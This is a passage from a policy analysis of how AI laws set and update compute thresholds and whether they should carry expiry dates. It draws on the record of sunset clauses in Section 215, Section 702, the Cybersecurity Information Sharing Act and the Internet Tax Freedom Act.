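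As in the Great American AI Act draft, these are only recommendations, and the old definitions stay in force if the legislature ignores them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency reset the threshold by regulation from 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined the models it covered partly by their training cost. As amended in 2026, it largely follows California's law, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same revenue test. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Because the threshold is written into the statute, the legislature would ordinarily have to pass a new law to change it.

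*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024), published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, recommends that legislators expressly authorize a technically capable agency to update the definition of "frontier model". US courts have become less willing to accept powers that an agency infers from vague wording, so an agency that changes a threshold without clear authority risks losing in court.

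Assigning someone to update a threshold does not guarantee that they will. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations that would apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined better criteria. The Commerce Department had not finalized any criteria when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

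If the largest training runs grow g-fold each year, they grow tenfold in t years, where g^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln g. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The table also shows slower rates, because growth may not continue at that pace.

| Growth per year (g) | Years to grow tenfold | Growth over a four-year review cycle |
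|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 81-fold |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 256-fold |
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 625-fold |

The EU threshold is a tenth of California's, a difference equal to less than two years of growth at the two faster rates. A threshold set at the frontier at the start of a four-year cycle would be far below it by the end. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025, a little over two years after the release of GPT-4, which it considers the first.

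The procedure for delegated acts is fast enough to keep up with the growth in training compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it increases by a factor of 1.4 during a three-month objection period and doubles if the period lasts six months. The risk is that the Commission waits for the review of the whole Act before considering a change to the threshold. With a yearly check like California's, compute would grow only fourfold between checks, but California's legislature must then act on the result.

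As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold can miss models as capable as those it once covered. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in 2.2 years. A developer who once needed 10^25 operations to train a model with a dangerous ability could then train an equally capable one with 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold.

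Cheaper hardware adds to the problem because more developers can afford a training run of any given size. The revenue test in California and New York exempts the smaller of these developers from the strictest duties, even if their models are dangerous.

Whether to raise or lower an outdated threshold therefore depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models should rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient.

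California's law points toward raising the compute threshold, because the department must recommend definitions that capture models at the frontier. The EU Act is less clear. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favors a higher threshold over time. But its definition of systemic risk also covers harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, which a model can still cause after better models have overtaken it.

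## Arguments for and against expiry dates, and the record in surveillance and technology law

Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, urges state and federal legislators to consider expiry dates for AI laws now, while the rules are still taking shape. The case rests on four premises:

1. AI changes faster than legislatures amend their laws.
2. Outdated rules survive through inertia.
3. An expiry date makes legislators examine a law before they keep it.
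4. Legislators agree on a temporary law more easily than on a lasting one.

Frazier illustrates inertia with a US rule that anyone who stops a long-haul truck at the roadside must put out warning triangles. The rule made sense when every truck had a driver, but complying with it in a driverless truck might mean paying somebody to ride along and put out the triangles. Some unions want to keep the rule, and regulators had not approved the obvious alternative, warning lights on the truck.

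The simplest sunset clause ends a law automatically, without a review. Frazier thinks this suits emergencies, when people may accept sweeping powers if they know when those powers will end. For other laws, he describes a trial period followed by a vote. The legislature can decide in advance how long the trial lasts, what criteria it will use to judge the law, how large a majority an extension needs, and whether an extension is permanent or starts another trial.

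He concedes that sunset clauses have often disappointed. Legislators may win over opponents by promising a faithful review, then make the law permanent after an evaluation that leaves out critical information. Vague criteria and poorly supported evaluators also leave companies unsure whether a law will last and how far to adapt to it.

As a remedy, Frazier proposes that AI researchers help write objective criteria and that university AI law centers serve as independent evaluators. He also recommends sunrise clauses for laws that rely on new regulators. Better evaluation would help undecided legislators, but not a legislature that has good evidence and still can't pass a bill.

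### Objections to the four premises

Hardly anyone disputes that AI is changing quickly. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, points out that the public could not yet use ChatGPT three years before he wrote. But a legislature too slow to amend a law may also be too slow to renew it, in which case protections lapse through deadlock. Cato raised this objection to the expiry dates in the Great American AI Act.

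AI safety and consumer groups have made a similar complaint about Congress while opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that Big Tech "knows it can stall legislation in Congress". Public Citizen's *Stop AI Preemption* says that Congress has failed for years to pass meaningful technology laws. If they are right, large companies could get rid of any law they dislike that has an expiry date just by stalling its renewal.

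Legislatures can also change rules without expiry dates quickly when enough people want them to. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes a 2014 Vermont law that required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Barack Obama signed a law that replaced such state rules with a far weaker federal standard. But the food industry had pushed for that change, and a bad rule with no powerful opponents might last much longer.

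Expiry is also a clumsy way to fix the truck rule. The triangles still make sense for trucks with drivers, so letting the rule lapse would remove a useful duty along with a pointless one. Renewing it unchanged would not solve the problem with driverless trucks. Regulators need to amend the rule, which they can do without an expiry date.

When a law has an expiry date, its supporters need votes to extend it, which gives lobbyists and individual legislators a chance to demand something in return. Legislators can also extend the law without examining it, as Utah's one-line extension showed. Companies may put off compliance if they expect the law to end, as Kysar warned.

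A time limit does not always make agreement easier. When two senators cut the proposed ban on state AI laws from ten years to five, the change did not satisfy people who objected to having no rules at all. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen (2025) said the new text "fixes nothing". Alvarez (2025), writing for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers either period dangerous without basic federal safeguards. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez also notes that Senator Marsha Blackburn ended up opposing her own five-year compromise.

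Four US laws with expiry dates give some idea of how these arguments work out in practice.

### Section 215: reform after a leak, then a lapse

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" for terrorism and intelligence investigations. The FBI needed an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually sits in secret.

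| When Congress acted | Votes | What changed | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | House 357–66, Senate 98–1 | Created the power | December 31, 2005 |
| March 2006, after two short extensions | House 251–174, Senate 89–10 | Let recipients challenge orders and required the FBI to show why records were relevant | December 31, 2009 |
| December 2009 to February 2011 | Three short extensions | Nothing | May 27, 2011 |
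| May 2011 | House 250–153, Senate 72–23 | Nothing | June 1, 2015 |
| June 2015 | House 338–88, Senate 67–32 | Ended the bulk collection of phone records | December 15, 2019 |
| November 2019 | Part of a stopgap funding law | Nothing | March 15, 2020 |

From 2006 the government used Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress then renewed the section four times before Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed the program in 2013. The program was secret, so the public could not debate it at those renewals.

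The expiry date of Section 215 mattered more once the public knew about the bulk collection of phone records. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the section did not authorize this collection. Supporters of the section needed a new law by June 1, so they could not preserve it by blocking reform. The Senate missed the deadline, and the section lapsed briefly before Congress passed the USA Freedom Act on June 2.

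Section 215 lapsed at its next deadline, in March 2020, and was not renewed, although large majorities in both chambers voted to keep it. The House passed a renewal 278 to 136 that month, and the Senate passed an amended version 80 to 16 in May. President Donald Trump threatened a veto, House leaders dropped their planned vote, and the two chambers never agreed on one text. The FBI could still use Section 215 for investigations that had begun before the lapse, but otherwise it had only an older and narrower power to obtain records.

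The history of Section 215 therefore supports both sides of the debate over expiry dates. Expiry helped turn a scandal into a reform, though it did not uncover the scandal, and it later ended a power that most legislators wanted to keep. AI laws that require public safety frameworks and incident reports would give legislators more to examine, but legislators would still depend on companies to disclose what happens inside their laboratories.

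### Section 702: a lapse that has not stopped the program

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without a separate court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net. The collected communications include messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

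Congress created Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 2008 and renewed it unchanged in 2012, by 301 to 118 in the House and 73 to 23 in the Senate. In January 2018 Congress renewed it again, by 256 to 164 in the House and 65 to 34 in the Senate, and required the FBI to get a court order before reading search results in certain criminal cases. Congress then used the annual defense bill to pass a short extension to April 19, 2024 (Congressional Research Service, *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension*, 2024).

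The April 2024 renewal involved much more scrutiny. The House rejected a warrant requirement on a 212–212 tie, then passed the bill 273 to 147, and the Senate passed it 60 to 34. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* counts 56 changes to the surveillance rules. One codified the FBI's internal approval procedures for searching Americans' data.

The FBI's published count of such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The renewal did not cause the whole fall, since the FBI already had approval procedures when Congress wrote them into law. Testimony published by the Brennan Center (2026), which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says that the FBI failed to track all of its searches, so the real number may be much higher. The same renewal also widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help,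 which shows that reopening a law can strengthen a power as well as restrain it.

The 2024 renewal lasted only two years, so Congress had to return to the issue in April 2026. It postponed the deadline to April 30 and then to June 12. On June 5, a procedural vote failed in the Senate, with seven Republicans joining Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026).

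Six days later the House rejected another short extension. DeCamp (2026) reports in *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* that the bill needed a two-thirds majority but failed 198 to 218. Nineteen Republicans voted against it, including Thomas Massie, who said Republicans would need a warrant requirement to pass the bill. Section 702 expired the next day.

Collection under Section 702 continued anyway. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders, and the directives that compel companies to help, stay in force until they expire. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, which the Brennan Center calculates will run until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need an order for each target, backed by probable cause.

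This wind-down period prevents a sudden gap, but it also reduces the pressure on Congress to act. By November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil society groups opposed using that bill because doing so would avoid a proper debate and vote.

Not everyone opposed the lapse. Members of both parties want the power back, but some would rather lose it than renew it without a warrant requirement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, celebrated the expiry in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026).

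An expiry date gives leverage to whoever is willing to let the law lapse. For surveillance powers, that is often people who want to protect the public from the government, but for safety duties on AI companies, it is often the companies themselves. The success of surveillance reformers in 2015 and 2024 is therefore weak evidence that expiry dates would improve AI safety rules, and better evidence for putting expiry dates on the powers that AI laws give to governments.

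The wind-down clause is easier to copy. An AI law could let auditors' licenses and companies' safety commitments run to the end of their terms after the statute expired, which would give Congress time to correct an accidental lapse.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act: one senator's veto

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they shared signs of cyber threats with each other or the federal government. The Senate passed its version by 74 to 21. The final law had a ten-year limit and expired at the end of September 2025.

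Congress has since revived the cyber information-sharing law for short periods in stopgap funding laws. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports a second lapse. The latest extension runs only until December 11, 2026, according to *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Business groups want a ten-year renewal in the defense bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026).

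There is little opposition to the law itself. A House committee voted unanimously in 2025 to renew it through 2035, and members of both parties in both chambers support a long-term extension. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee. Paul will support a long-term renewal only if it includes an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The amendment addresses a serious issue, but it has little to do with sharing warnings about hackers.

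The expiry date hasn't led Congress to update the law either. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share such warnings, wants the law to cover newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He favors a medium-term renewal of the current text to give lawmakers time to work on the changes. Instead, Congress has passed stopgap extensions that keep the old text, and the debate has stayed on the next deadline.

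Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from joining. The damage seems modest so far, partly because companies benefit from sharing and can keep doing it voluntarily. An AI company has less reason to keep paying for an audit once the law no longer requires it.

This is the clearest unwanted lapse of the four, and the circumstances could easily recur with AI. A federal AI law would also have to pass through committees whose leaders can hold it up over an unrelated issue. In the earlier calculation, r is the chance that the legislature renews a good law, and it can be low even when the law has wide support.

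### The Internet Tax Freedom Act: temporary for 17 years

In 1998 Congress banned state and local governments for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that singled out electronic commerce. States that already taxed internet access could continue to do so.

Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* lists eight extensions before the ban became permanent. Only two changed its substance:

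- In 2004 Congress extended the ban to broadband service over telephone lines, excluded internet phone calls and ordered a study of the effects on state revenue and broadband adoption.
- In 2007 it withdrew the exemption from states that had voluntarily repealed their taxes.

The other six extensions changed only the date. Five of them came in 2014 and 2015, and one lasted 11 days.

The ban also lapsed in November 2003, even though both chambers wanted to continue it. The House had passed a permanent version (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2004), while the Senate preferred a four-year extension. The Senate passed its version 93 to 3 in April 2004 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Senate Votes to Extend Internet Tax Moratorium to 2007*, 2004), but the chambers did not agree on a similar text until that November.

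Congress made the ban permanent in February 2016 as part of a customs bill, which the Senate passed 75 to 20, according to The Tax Adviser. Although the extension was popular, Senator Dick Durbin was able to use it as leverage. He held up the vote until the majority leader promised a separate vote on another internet tax bill, as 24/7 Wall St. (2016) reports.

Expiry dates brought some useful scrutiny to the ban on taxing internet access, since the definition of internet access needed updating as technology changed. Mainly, though, they delayed a permanent ban. That doesn't prove the outcome was bad, because Congress may have concluded that the ban was good policy. But opposition also shrank while the ban was temporary. Thirteen states originally had taxes to protect, but by 2016 only seven still collected them, and most other states had no such revenue to lose.

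This law is the closest of the four to a temporary federal ban on state AI rules. After several years under such a ban, many states would have no working AI law to defend, and companies would be used to operating without one. But the tax ban was narrow, as Alvarez and Bullock both stress. It covered a single, well-understood activity, whereas a ban on regulating AI development would cover risks that nobody has yet identified.

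Bullock suggests that preemption should last about two years rather than three, and cover narrow categories of state law. Shorter periods give Congress more chances to correct a mistake, but the last few extensions of the tax ban show that legislators may make little use of them. Bullock also warns that blocking state laws first would reduce Congress's incentive to pass its own rules. An expiry date restores some of that incentive if companies believe Congress might let preemption end.

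### Reviews without an expiry date

Where legislators won't accept a sunset clause, Frazier recommends frequent and rigorous reviews, and cites two sets of results from US agencies. Between 2001 and 2006, nine agencies analyzed more than 1,300 regulations and changed few of them. By 2014, a study of hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies found that the agencies had revised, clarified or removed regulatory text 90 percent of the time.

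Both sets of figures come from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which published them in 2007 and 2014. In the 2007 study, agencies said that their voluntary reviews led to action more often than reviews required by law. The 2014 study covered reviews that agencies had planned after President Obama told them in 2011 to look for rules worth modifying or repealing.

The difference between the two results is therefore partly due to which rules the agencies selected. Frazier infers from the 90 percent figure that legislators probably make many mistakes in statutes too. That may well be true, but the agencies had picked these rules for attention, so the high rate of change among them doesn't show how many rules in general need changing.

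Reviews can still produce large savings without any regulation having to lapse. Frazier cites three examples from Joseph Aldy of the Harvard Kennedy School, including a change to chemical hazard labels that would save US manufacturers about $2.5 billion over five years. Another change removed requirements on the dairy industry that overlapped with a second agency's rules, saving about $650 million over the same period.

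Unlike agencies, which can usually amend their own regulations, most reviewers of AI laws cannot amend the laws they review. The European Commission, for example, had no power to close the gap it found in the AI Act's prohibitions during its first yearly review.

Aldy suggests that when agencies issue a major rule, they explain how they will reassess it later. Legislators could do the same in an AI statute by naming the data that companies must provide and the results that would justify a change. They could also require a vote on the reviewer's recommendations by a set date, with the law staying in force if the vote failed. Legislators would then have to consider the recommendations, but a single holdout could not end the law.
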